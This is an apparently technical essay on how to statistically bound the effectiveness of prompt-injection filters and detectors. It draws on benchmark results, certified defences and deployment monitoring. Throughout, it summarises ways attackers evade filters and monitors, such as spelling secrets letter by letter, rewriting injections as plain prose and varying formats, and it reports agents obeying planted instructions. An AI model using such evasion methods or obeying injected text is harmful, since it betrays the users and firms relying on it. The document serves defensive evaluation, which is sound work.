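| Campaign | 5 | 90% | 85% | 2.92 |
| Campaign | 5 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

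A high attack success rate therefore does not prove that a test is good. If attackers break weak and good filters equally often, they can show that a particular filter is breakable, but the firm cannot use their results to choose between filters.

Attackers who rarely succeed are not much use either. If they break 10% of weak filters and 5% of good ones, 20 failed campaigns raise the odds that a filter is good only threefold. The confidence bound would still be 14%, because it applies to these attackers' success rate, however skilled they are.

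*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates attacks on two monitors that check an agent's proposed actions, one with naive rules and one with stricter rules. Attackers who made a single attempt with a disguised injection succeeded about 15% of the time against either monitor. Attackers who had 25 attempts, and who also varied details such as how they wrote a recipient's address, succeeded 84.6% of the time against the naive monitor and 30.8% against the strict one. If a single-attempt attacker fails, we learn nothing about which monitor was in place. If a 25-attempt attacker fails, we gain about 2.2 bits of evidence that it was the strict one, because that failure is about 4.5 times as likely against the strict monitor. The exact rates depend on assumptions about how readily the simulated model obeys injections.

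### Testing the attackers on a weakened filter

To find q₁, the firm needs a positive control, a filter that the attackers ought to break. It can use one that others have already broken (see the previous section). It can also weaken a copy of its own filter, for example by removing some rules or retraining it without one kind of injection. It then mixes campaigns against the weakened copy with the real ones, without telling the attackers which version they face.

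The weakness should be about as hard to find as one the real filter might have. If the weakened copy lets through anything in French, the attackers will soon notice, but this doesn't show that they could find a subtler gap.

Running only a few control campaigns leaves q₁ very uncertain. If the attackers break the weakened copy in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. With q₀ at 10%, using that bound instead of the observed 90% reduces the evidence from each failed campaign against the real filter from 3.17 bits to 1.19.

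The rate for good filters, q₀, is harder to measure because the firm has no filter that it knows to be good. Kaur therefore assumes a cautiously high value, which gives a lower limit on the evidence. If the attackers break 90% of weak filters and might break up to half of good ones, a failed campaign gives at least 2.3 bits of evidence that the filter is good.

The output filter study shows why the control matters. When the program attacked the output filter alone, the natural control was the same chatbot with no defence, which soon revealed everything. When it attacked the combined defences, the control was the same combination without the output filter. In 5,000 attacks on that control, the program got a few fragments of the instructions but none of the secrets. Because it couldn't steal a secret even with the output filter off, its failure against the full combination is almost no evidence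 about whether the output filter protects secrets.

Other tests have something closer to a working control. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in July 2026, running in Anthropic's own software. If each scenario counts as one independent campaign, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. VentureBeat reports that in another test with 129 browser environments, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against an Anthropic browser agent without its safeguards. If Anthropic used an equally capable attacker both times, the lack of successful attacks on Opus 5 is good evidence of an improvement.

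Attacks that break a weak system also won't necessarily work on a strong one. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The firm should therefore collect texts that beat the strongest filters it can find and test its own filter with them. Texts that beat only the weakened copy are less likely to work.

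### Success within k attempts

Some developers now report the probability that an attacker succeeds within k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the filter has 99% recall and the agent model obeys every injection that gets through. An attacker with 300 independent attempts then has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A deterministic filter always treats the same text the same way, so resending a failed text can work only if the filter let it through and the agent model happened to ignore it. But the attacker can reuse a working text at will, so k measures only the effort needed for the first success.

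Success within k attempts also depends on how much the scenarios differ. If an attack succeeds in scenario i with probability p_i on each attempt, the success rate across scenarios is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the p_i, and it can be much lower, because repeated attempts add little in scenarios where the attack rarely works.

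Published results show this. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last row comes from NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The last column shows what the simple formula predicts from the success rate for one attempt.

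| Target | One attempt | Reported success within k attempts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | 100% |

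The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. But they show that a firm can't predict the success rate over 100 attempts from the rate for one. Opus 4.5 withstood 100 attempts in 37% of cases, while the formula gives less than 1%.

CAISI's test repeated the same attacks 25 times, so the rise in success from 57% to 80% comes from the agent behaving differently from run to run. An attacker needs no skill to benefit from this variation. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the same model, success rose from 11% to 81% on tasks they hadn't used while writing the attacks.

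Testers often estimate success within k attempts from a longer run. If c of n attempts succeeded, they calculate the probability that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

*CORTEX* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026) points out that this is an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − p)^k if the trials are independent and have the same success probability. An adaptive campaign violates both conditions. Say an attacker makes 400 attempts, and ten succeed, all among the last 20. The formula gives a 40% chance of success within 20 attempts, although the first 380 attempts all failed. For an adaptive attacker, the firm should instead measure the share of campaigns that had succeeded by attempt k.

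### What developers disclose

AI developers' reports vary in how much of this a reader can reconstruct. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded. That share was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards, and Anthropic gives sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If every environment used its full allowance, there were 22 to 32 environments. The 30 to 45 successes could all have occurred in one environment or been spread across all of them, so the share of campaigns with at least one success could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

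The figures for Opus 5 are more useful because they give success at both 1 and 15 attempts. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, only compares the model with earlier ones. It describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation reported, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A buyer can't derive a bound from this without the number of campaigns and attempts.

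According to VentureBeat, OpenAI publishes a single robustness score, which was 0.998 for one version of GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is one minus the attack success rate, that rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat says the score covers known attacks in one setting, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's rates for adaptive attackers. Google and Meta gave no such figure in their system cards.

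Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None described how the trials depended on each other. Kaur's reporting template includes both, along with the unit of trial, the positive control and the two rates q₁ and q₀. A firm buying a filter should ask the vendor for the same information and the success rate at several values of k.

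### Forecasting what more attempts would find

Testers can run hundreds or thousands of attempts, but a widely used agent may face millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the results of many queries from a small sample.

They start from the observation that a query that fails once may succeed on another run, because models partly choose their words at random. For each query they estimate p, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then transform it into a score:

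ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous queries, they assume a straight-line relationship between this score and the logarithm of the query's rarity. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to rarer queries.

A tester could apply the same method to 1,000 planted injections. Suppose one in 100 works at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 works at least 1% of the time. Then −log p, where p is the success rate, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in rarity, one injection in 10,000 will work at least 4.6% of the time and one in 100,000 at least 13%. No injection in the sample works close to 13% of the time, but the forecast implies that a larger set would contain one that does.

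In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. When they forecast the risk of the most dangerous query across a range of sample sizes, their method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts are accurate enough for warning a firm about a bad filter, but an error of up to a factor of ten is too large for an acceptance rule that has to distinguish 99% recall from 98%.

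The method also needs injections that work only some of the time. If both the filter and the agent model are deterministic, each injection either always works or never does, so if every injection in a sample fails, the firm has nothing to extrapolate from. It could use the filter's suspicion scores instead, but it would have to show that their extreme values follow a similar line.

More importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same source as the sample. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt and that they didn't study this. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the defences that broke under extended adaptive attack did so suddenly, after long periods in which the attacker got almost nothing. One of them, which puts security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, leaked only minor fragments in a 25-round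 test, but leaked the secrets in round 277 of a longer campaign. Extrapolating from the first 25 rounds would not have predicted this.

### When new bypasses stop turning up

A discovery curve plots the number of different bypasses found against the effort spent looking for them. If the curve flattens, the attackers keep finding bypasses that the firm already knows, which suggests that few others remain.

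A formula called the Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this. If n successful campaigns have used various methods, and f₁ of those methods appeared only once, the chance that the next success uses a new method is about

f₁ / n

For example, if 40 successful campaigns against an early version of the filter used 12 methods, and two of these methods appeared only once, the chance that the next successful campaign would use a new method is about 5%. The firm would learn that its attackers have little left to find in that version. This calculation needs successful campaigns, so it is useful while the vendor is still repairing the filter but nearly useless once all the campaigns fail.

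A flat curve can also mean that the attackers have run out of ideas. The firm can check this by bringing in people or programs that work differently. If they soon find new bypasses, the curve flattened because the first group had reached its limits. In CAISI's attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time, but a new team then wrote better ones.

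Forecasts and discovery curves cannot bound the success rate of a new method of attack, because both estimate what the same attackers would find if they continued in the same way. If those attackers would never try a certain method, their results would be the same whether it worked 0% or 100% of the time. The output filter's discovery curve stayed at zero for thousands of attacks, so a forecast based on it would also have been zero. Yet the paper describes a way past the filter, which is to have the model spell out the secret one letter at a time.

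## Can anything be proved without sampling?

Every bound so far has come from a sample, so it applies only to injections or attackers like the ones in the test. A proof could cover every input in a defined set, including attacks that nobody has written yet.

### Erasing text and checking the rest

In 2023, attack programs could get a chatbot to answer a harmful prompt by adding about 20 nonsense tokens to the end of it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It uses a checker, which can be any model that labels a prompt harmful or safe:

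1. Run the checker on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the checker labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose d is 20 and the attacker has added 15 tokens. The version with 15 tokens erased is the original harmful prompt. If the checker detects that prompt on its own, no added ending of up to 20 tokens can hide it. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^90 such endings, and the guarantee covers all of them without testing any.

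For harmful prompts P and any added ending α of at most d tokens, the theorem is

share of P + α that erase-and-check catches ≥ share of P that the checker catches

The right-hand side is the checker's recall, which still has to be estimated from a sample. Kumar and colleagues report a certified rate of 92% with Llama 2 as the checker, measured on 520 harmful prompts. They ran Llama 2 60,000 times on these prompts to average out its randomness, but the repeated runs give little information about other harmful prompts. If the 520 were a random sample, the lower bound on recall would be about 90%. A smaller checker, DistilBERT, caught all 120 harmful prompts in its test, which gives a lower bound of 97.5%. Its training prompts came from the same collection, so that bound may not hold for prompts from elsewhere.

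The extra checks also cause false alarms, because one wrong label is enough to reject a harmless prompt. When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the method still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The number of calls to the checker depends on where the attacker can add text. The table applies Kumar and colleagues' formulas to a text of n = 1,000 tokens, with d = 20.

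| What the attacker adds | Calls grow as | Calls for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One passage at the end | d | 20 |
| One passage anywhere | nd | 20,000 |
| Two passages anywhere | (nd)² | hundreds of millions |
| 20 single tokens anywhere | n^d | about 3 × 10^41 |

Even for prompts averaging about 14 tokens, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered single tokens, but a later attack that beat CommandSans by breaking up words with punctuation came close to doing so.

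Kumar and colleagues also developed faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it caught over 90% of harmful prompts with 20 added tokens. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and it caught over 94% after nine rounds. The attack program tuned the added tokens against the checker alone, so these rates don't measure how well the faster versions would work against an attacker who adapts to the erasing.

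### From prompts to documents

Erase-and-check classifies a whole prompt, so it is a detector. The invoice firm could run it on whole invoices, but a filter also has to find the passage to delete.

The filter could check short stretches of the invoice instead of erasing them. It would run the checker on every stretch of up to, say, 50 tokens, delete any that the checker flags, and repeat until none are flagged. Every round but the last shortens the invoice, so the process must end. If the checker always gives the same answer for the same text, the final invoice contains no stretch of up to 50 tokens that it would flag, including stretches formed when a deletion joined two pieces.

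The checker would also need the user's request, because some text is harmful only in certain contexts. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful in any prompt, but a request for payment is normal in an invoice.

A 1,000-token invoice contains 48,775 such stretches, so each round would take that many calls. Suppose the firm accepts false removals in 1% of clean invoices. If false alarms were independent, the checker could wrongly flag only about one stretch in five million. Overlapping stretches tend to get the same label, so the real requirement is less strict but would still be hard to meet.

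An attacker could also easily get around the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed set of harmful prompts that the attacker can only add to. Someone who plants an injection chooses all its words, so they can reword it until the checker no longer recognises it, even with nothing added. They can also make it longer than 50 tokens or spread it across the page.

### A box around known toxic texts

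In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a guardrail classifier catches every input in a harmful region. Such a classifier scores a text for harmfulness and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on toxic language rather than injections.

Before it calculates a score, such a classifier converts the text into a long list of numbers, x, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The score is

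σ(w · x + b)

where w and b come from training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1 without changing the order. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box, or hyper-rectangle, around the resulting points. They rotated the box to make it fit tightly. The lowest score in the box is always at one corner, where the value before σ is

z_min = Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b

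Here l_i and u_i are the limits of the box in dimension i. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

None of the classifiers passed. Kezins and colleagues tried a single box and several smaller boxes around clusters of points, each with two thresholds. Every configuration had a hole, a point inside a box that scored too low to be flagged.

This result was inevitable for the single boxes because each classifier gave some of the 10,000 toxic texts a score of 0.07 or less, well below every threshold. Any box around all the texts therefore had to include texts that the classifier missed. Running the classifiers on the texts would have revealed the same weakness.

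It had not appeared in a smaller sample of 100 toxic texts, whose lowest score Kezins and colleagues had used as the more cautious threshold. As with the threshold rule for filters, a threshold set at the hardest of 100 examples supports a recall of only 97% at 95% confidence, so it could still miss 300 toxic texts in 10,000.

A box in this space can also include points that no text produces, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert a hole back into a text that would exploit it. The box can leave out many toxic texts too. When they built Llama's box from 9,900 texts and tested it on another 100, it contained only 23% of them, so even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%.

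They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the share was 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. But at the same threshold, Llama's classifier had flagged all 100 toxic texts in its own test, which would be almost impossible if it missed 20% of such texts. So the 80% is more likely to come from a poor fit than from the classifier's recall.

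The proof covers only the classifier's last step. It doesn't verify the earlier layers, which convert text into a point, and an attacker controls that text. A firm that wanted a similar proof for injections would also have to draw its box around known injections, so the box would depend on a sample.

### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

A proof is easier if the attacker's words never reach the model that chooses the agent's actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model chooses the actions. The quarantined model can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance.

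None of these can carry a free-text instruction, even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model. A date is equally safe if a program accepts only a valid day, month and year. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could encode text.

In one example, a shopping agent reads product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median scores and the number of reviews, so a planted command in a review can't reach it.

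A false score can still get through, and Jacob and colleagues' guarantee does not cover misleading values. Using the median score limits the influence of one dishonest review, but not of an attacker who writes most of the reviews. The invoice firm has a worse problem, because the attacker's account number would pass a format check.

If a field has few possible values, the firm can test them all. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent converts emails into one-hour meeting slots, and a seven-day week has 63 such slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The firm can try every slot for a given request and calendar, but a model whose behavior varies between runs would still need repeated trials.

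Text can also get back to the privileged model through the agent's own output. The scheduling agent stores the meeting's description where the privileged model can't read it, then copies it into the user's calendar. The privileged model reads that calendar, so an injection in the description could reach it during a later task unless the designer also treats calendar entries as untrusted.

### How much of Tool Result Parsing is guaranteed?

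Tool Result Parsing, which keeps only the data an agent expects, has part of this structure. In Yu and colleagues' published prompts, a model chooses the fields and formats before the tool result arrives, so an injection in that result can't change them.

After that, the method relies on the model's judgement. A model is instructed to ignore any commands in the untrusted text, then reads it and writes out the values. The paper doesn't describe a separate program that checks, for example, whether a value given as a date is a date. The model can also request a string, which may contain an instruction. CheckTool, the module for long text, offers no guarantee either.

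The firm could get a guarantee for number and date fields by adding a program that rejects any value in them that isn't a number or a date. The firm would have to keep testing the string fields and CheckTool with planted injections.

AgentSys, a defence that gives each tool result to a separate worker model, has a similar gap. The worker returns only the fields that the main agent asked for. In the abstract of *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the returned values as "schema-validated", but the main agent accepts any valid JSON object. They acknowledge that string fields can still contain an attacker's text.

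### What it costs to give up free text

The table shows how such restrictions affected agents on AgentDojo. The task completion figures come from runs without attacks, and the attacks use AgentDojo's standard template. Each arrow points from the result without a defence to the result with one.

| Defence | Agent model | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Result Parsing, without CheckTool | gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 54.6% | 26.5% → 4.5% |
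| Tool Result Parsing, without CheckTool | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 38.1% | 22.2% → 1.7% |
| Tool Result Parsing, without CheckTool | Qwen3 32B | 83.5% → 63.9% | 29.8% → 2.0% |
| AgentSys, separation only | GPT-4o mini | 63.5% → 56.1% | 30.7% → 2.2% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 63.5% → 30.0% | 30.7% → 0% |

CaMeL keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans the actions. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system on a small model, so it may be that the drop is usually smaller.

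Adding CheckTool to Tool Result Parsing further reduced attack success, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed. When CheckTool ran first, no attack on Qwen3 succeeded, but Qwen3 completed only 37.1% of tasks when there was no attack.

Strict formats also take design work. To fix a software bug without showing the privileged model the bug report, Jacob and colleagues have a quarantined model reduce the report to a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. A planner that hasn't read the report uses these to propose three repairs, and a judge that has read it returns only the number of the best one.

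Some tasks can't be reduced in this way. The recruitment firm wants a written summary of each CV. If the summary went straight to the recruiter, bypassing the privileged model, a planted sentence couldn't trigger other actions, but it could still slant the summary. A score from 0 to 10 could be slanted too, because the candidate could plant a request for a 10.

### What the firm still has to sample

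| Guarantee | What needs no attack testing | What still needs a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Short additions to an injection that the checker recognises | The checker's recall, new wordings and false alarms |
| A verified box, if the proof succeeds | The classifier's last step for points inside the box | The share of real injections inside the box, and false alarms |
| Numbers, dates and fixed choices | Free-text instructions in those fields | False values, lost or altered data, and any text fields |

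If the invoice firm uses a program to pass on the amount, due date and account number, and sends only the notes field through its filter, it can put all 299 planted injections in the notes. It can test the program like any other software, including with values just outside the permitted formats. It also needs a separate sample of invoices with false amounts and account numbers, to test whether comparing them with the supplier's records stops the payments.

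## Does the result still hold after deployment?

Suppose the invoice firm's filter removes all 299 planted injections and the firm deploys it. The result covers injections by the same writers, in invoices like those the firm sampled, processed by the same version of the filter at the same settings. Within a year, attackers will have new techniques, the firm will have new suppliers, and the vendor will have updated the filter.

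Even a perfect test score doesn't limit how many injections a filter could miss after deployment. A filter that removes every injection in English and none in Polish passes any English test, but misses every injection once attackers write in Polish. As Kaur argues, the firm can set a limit only by adding an assumption about how the test relates to the traffic in service.

The firm can at least state that assumption. If no injection is more than c times as likely to turn up in service as in the test, then

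miss rate in service ≤ c × miss rate in the test

With c = 5, the firm's bound of 1% becomes 5%. This doesn't work for injections that the test could never have contained, because no finite c covers them. If such injections make up a share s of the real ones, the firm has to allow for the filter missing them all:

miss rate in service ≤ (1 − s) · b + s

where b is the bound for the kinds of injection in the test, provided their mix stays the same. If s is 10% and b is 1%, the limit is 10.9%. Planting more injections of the old kinds could never bring it below 10%.

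### New attacks

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much worse detectors perform when attacks come from an unfamiliar source. Fomin trained detectors that read a language model's internal activations, using 18 collections with about 105,000 harmful and harmless texts. When training and test examples came from the same collections, a detector based on Llama 3.1 8B scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing.

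One reason is that 11 of the collections contain only malicious examples or only harmless ones. A detector can score well on them by recognising which collection an example comes from, without learning to identify attacks.

AdvGuard, presented in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), is a counterexample. It detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. It was trained four times, leaving out a different one of four attack families each time, and caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the omitted family, with no false alarms. But all four families are attempts to extract those instructions, while injections can have any goal. The test also included only four trials on a new family, so by the bound for failed campaigns, AdvGuard could still fail on as many as 53% of new families.

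### Detectors that miss with confidence

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three public detectors, one from Protect AI and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless chatbot prompts, and used the same threshold in all the other tests. As a fourth detector, Biswas asked an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5 7B, whether the text contained an injection.

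The attacks were 263 injections typed directly as prompts, 396 jailbreaks, and 210 instructions added to the end of emails and tables. Sixty of the added instructions insert scams or misinformation. The other 150 change how the model answers, for example by making it reply in emoji, in code or in another language. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and the share of clean emails and tables it flagged.

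| | Protect AI | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Changes of behaviour in documents missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Clean documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

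Even without the new attacks, the detectors missed many of the direct injections. Nobody could have predicted a detector's result on one kind of input from its result on another. The larger Prompt-Guard missed 1% of jailbreaks but 69% of the instructions that changed the model's behaviour. Protect AI's detector flagged 40% of clean documents but only 31% of documents with such an instruction, so flagging documents at random would have worked better.

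Biswas also measured severity, which is how sure a detector is that the attacks it misses are harmless:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − p_i)

summed over the set M of missed attacks. Wherever a detector missed at least ten attacks, S was between 0.99 and 1.00. This is less striking than it looks. The three public detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so an attack they missed had to score below 0.028, and S could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored only 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below the thresholds.

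Calibration error, a common measure of whether scores can be trusted, can hide the problem. In a test with 778 clean documents and 60 scam and misinformation attacks, the larger Prompt-Guard's calibration error was only 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall figure was low because the clean documents dominated the average.

Because of these scores, some review queues would not catch the missed attacks. A firm might have people check every document that scores between 0.2 and 0.8, because the detector's result seems uncertain in that range. The missed attacks would never reach the queue because their scores fall outside that range, as a delivery note's would.

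Reviewers could instead read the documents with the highest scores, whatever those scores are, but this works only if the detector ranks attacks above clean documents. If the firm set the cut-off so that 1% of clean documents entered the queue, Protect AI's scores would place one of the 150 instructions that change the model's behaviour in the queue, and the larger Prompt-Guard's scores would place six. A random 1% of all documents would contain one or two. Qwen is more promising because, although its threshold was wrong, it ranked a document with such an instruction above a clean one 91% of the time.

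### Did the missed injections work?

Biswas had two small Qwen models summarise the documents with no other defence, measured how often the summaries showed the injected behaviour, and subtracted the rate for clean documents.

The injections worked 41% of the time on one small model and 43% on the other. Those that Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt-Guard missed worked about as often (38–44%) as those they caught (37–46%). These two detectors let through 53–68% of the injections that worked, and the smaller Prompt-Guard let through 97–98%. Instructions to write the summary in emoji worked every time, although such a summary does little damage. A current commercial agent would probably obey fewer of these injections than the two small models did.

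Biswas then had a language model rewrite 91 of the injections as ordinary prose, four times each, and kept the lowest-scoring version of each. The share that the larger Prompt-Guard missed rose from 59% to 99%. The rewriting also weakened the injections, so only 15% got past the detector and still worked, whereas 38% of the originals worked when there was no detector.

All of these were detectors, so their miss rates don't carry over to filters that edit text. But the problem with the scores also affects any filter that deletes text scoring above a threshold, and any detector a firm uses to choose which passed documents people should check.

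### New documents and new places for injections

The same injection can be easier or harder to detect depending on the surrounding document. Biswas surrounded fixed instructions with 600 characters of other text. Protect AI's detector gave the instructions an average score of 0.600 when that text was meaningless padding and 0.007 when it was a coherent document.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text. One had almost perfect recall elsewhere but found only 43.5% of the attacks in the programming-code test. False alarms changed too. A detector that did very well on text like its training data flagged about a third of harmless texts on security topics from public sources. Another flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, with no change in recall. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult texts, so a firm shouldn't expect these rates in service. But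 the results show that the firm's limit on false removals can go out of date as easily as its recall.

When Shire and Kim added difficult harmless texts to the training data, false alarms almost disappeared on test texts written the same way as those but remained common on texts from other sources.

A new tool can also bring in injections from places the test never covered. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 tasks and 56 attacks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its software tracks 12 kinds of place where such an agent reads text, including settings files, error messages, logs and the output of programs it has just run. A filter that works on web pages may do badly on error messages, or the firm may never have connected the filter to them.

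On the tasks where agents were most vulnerable, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Two classifiers built to keep chat conversations safe reduced this only to about 44%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a simple context filter, in which the agent's own model rewrote each tool result as neutral facts. With this filter, attack success fell by 16 percentage points on average but rose slightly for two of the five models. Some models ran more tasks with one defence than with another, so those two increases may not be real.

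### Changes to the system

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) observes that people usually evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. The program around the model determines which tools the model has and how it receives their results, and this can matter as much as the model itself.

Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in one agent program and repeated them with the same models in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. This doesn't show that the other two programs are safer. Some of the attacks might also have failed on a second run of the original program, and because they repeated only successful attacks, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't find any that work only in the other two programs.

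A firm therefore can't assume that an attack success rate measured with one agent program will hold for another. Even a miss rate measured on the filtered text can change. For example, if the new program splits long pages before the filter processes them, the filter may receive only half an injection at a time.

A filter that calls a commercial model may also behave differently after the provider updates the model, even if the firm changes nothing. The firm should use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and record that version with the test result.

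### What a year without incidents proves

Every quiet month after deployment seems to add to the evidence that the filter works. Let q be the probability that a document causes harm despite the filter, and suppose the firm starts out with no idea what q is, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After n documents without harm, the probability that the next m are also harmless is

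∫ (1 − q)^(n + m) dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n documents without harm, the chance that the next n will also be harmless is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or just over one half. After 10,000 documents without harm, the chance of no harm is about 50% over the next 10,000, 9% over the next 100,000, and 1% over the next million.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. A firm that was initially 50% sure its filter was perfect would now be 99.99% sure. But that certainty comes mostly from the starting belief, which the record of defences against adaptive attackers does not support.

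The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the harm, which often doesn't happen. In the INFUSE tests, GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the injections but completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It therefore did both in at least 20.6% of those runs, and the user would have received the work they asked for.

The recruitment firm receives 30 CVs with injections a year. If its filter misses half of them and somebody notices one miss in 20, the chance that the firm hears of no incident all year is 0.95^15, or 46%. With no filter, the chance would be 21%.

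### Test injections in live traffic

Missed injections are so hard to notice that the firm has to test for them. It can put harmless injections in copies of real invoices, run the copies through the deployed system with payments switched off, and check whether the filter removes the injections. Each injection should be an instruction to do something that leaves a trace, such as adding a specific reference number to a note.

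Jarmak separates whether an automatic check ran on the right item from whether its judgement is any good. Test injections work very well for checking the first. If an update has switched the filter off, or a new tool bypasses it, the firm will find out within a day, as long as it plants test injections in every place where text enters.

Planted injections can also reveal a drop in the filter's recall. Suppose the firm plants ten unrelated injections a day and raises an alarm if the filter misses three or more in a week. If recall falls from 99% to 90%, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off within a week. A filter that stays at 99% causes a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. Smaller drops take longer to notice, and a fall to 98% triggers the alarm in only one week in six.

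Test injections can't reveal kinds of attack the firm hasn't thought of. They also lose their value if they share a label or format the filter could learn to recognise, so the firm has to keep changing them.

### Random review of what the filter passed

Reviewers can run a continuous elusion test by checking random samples of the documents that the filter passes. This can uncover attacks that nobody thought to plant. If they also compare each sampled document with its original, they can find text that the filter removed by mistake.

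How much this review can find depends on how common injections are. If the recruitment firm reviews 10 CVs a day, about 11 of the 3,650 it reads in a year will have arrived with an injection. A filter that misses 10% of injections will leave about one of those intact. For an agent that reads web pages, with 8 injections per million pages, reviewing 10 pages a day would find about one injection every 34 years, even if the filter removed nothing.

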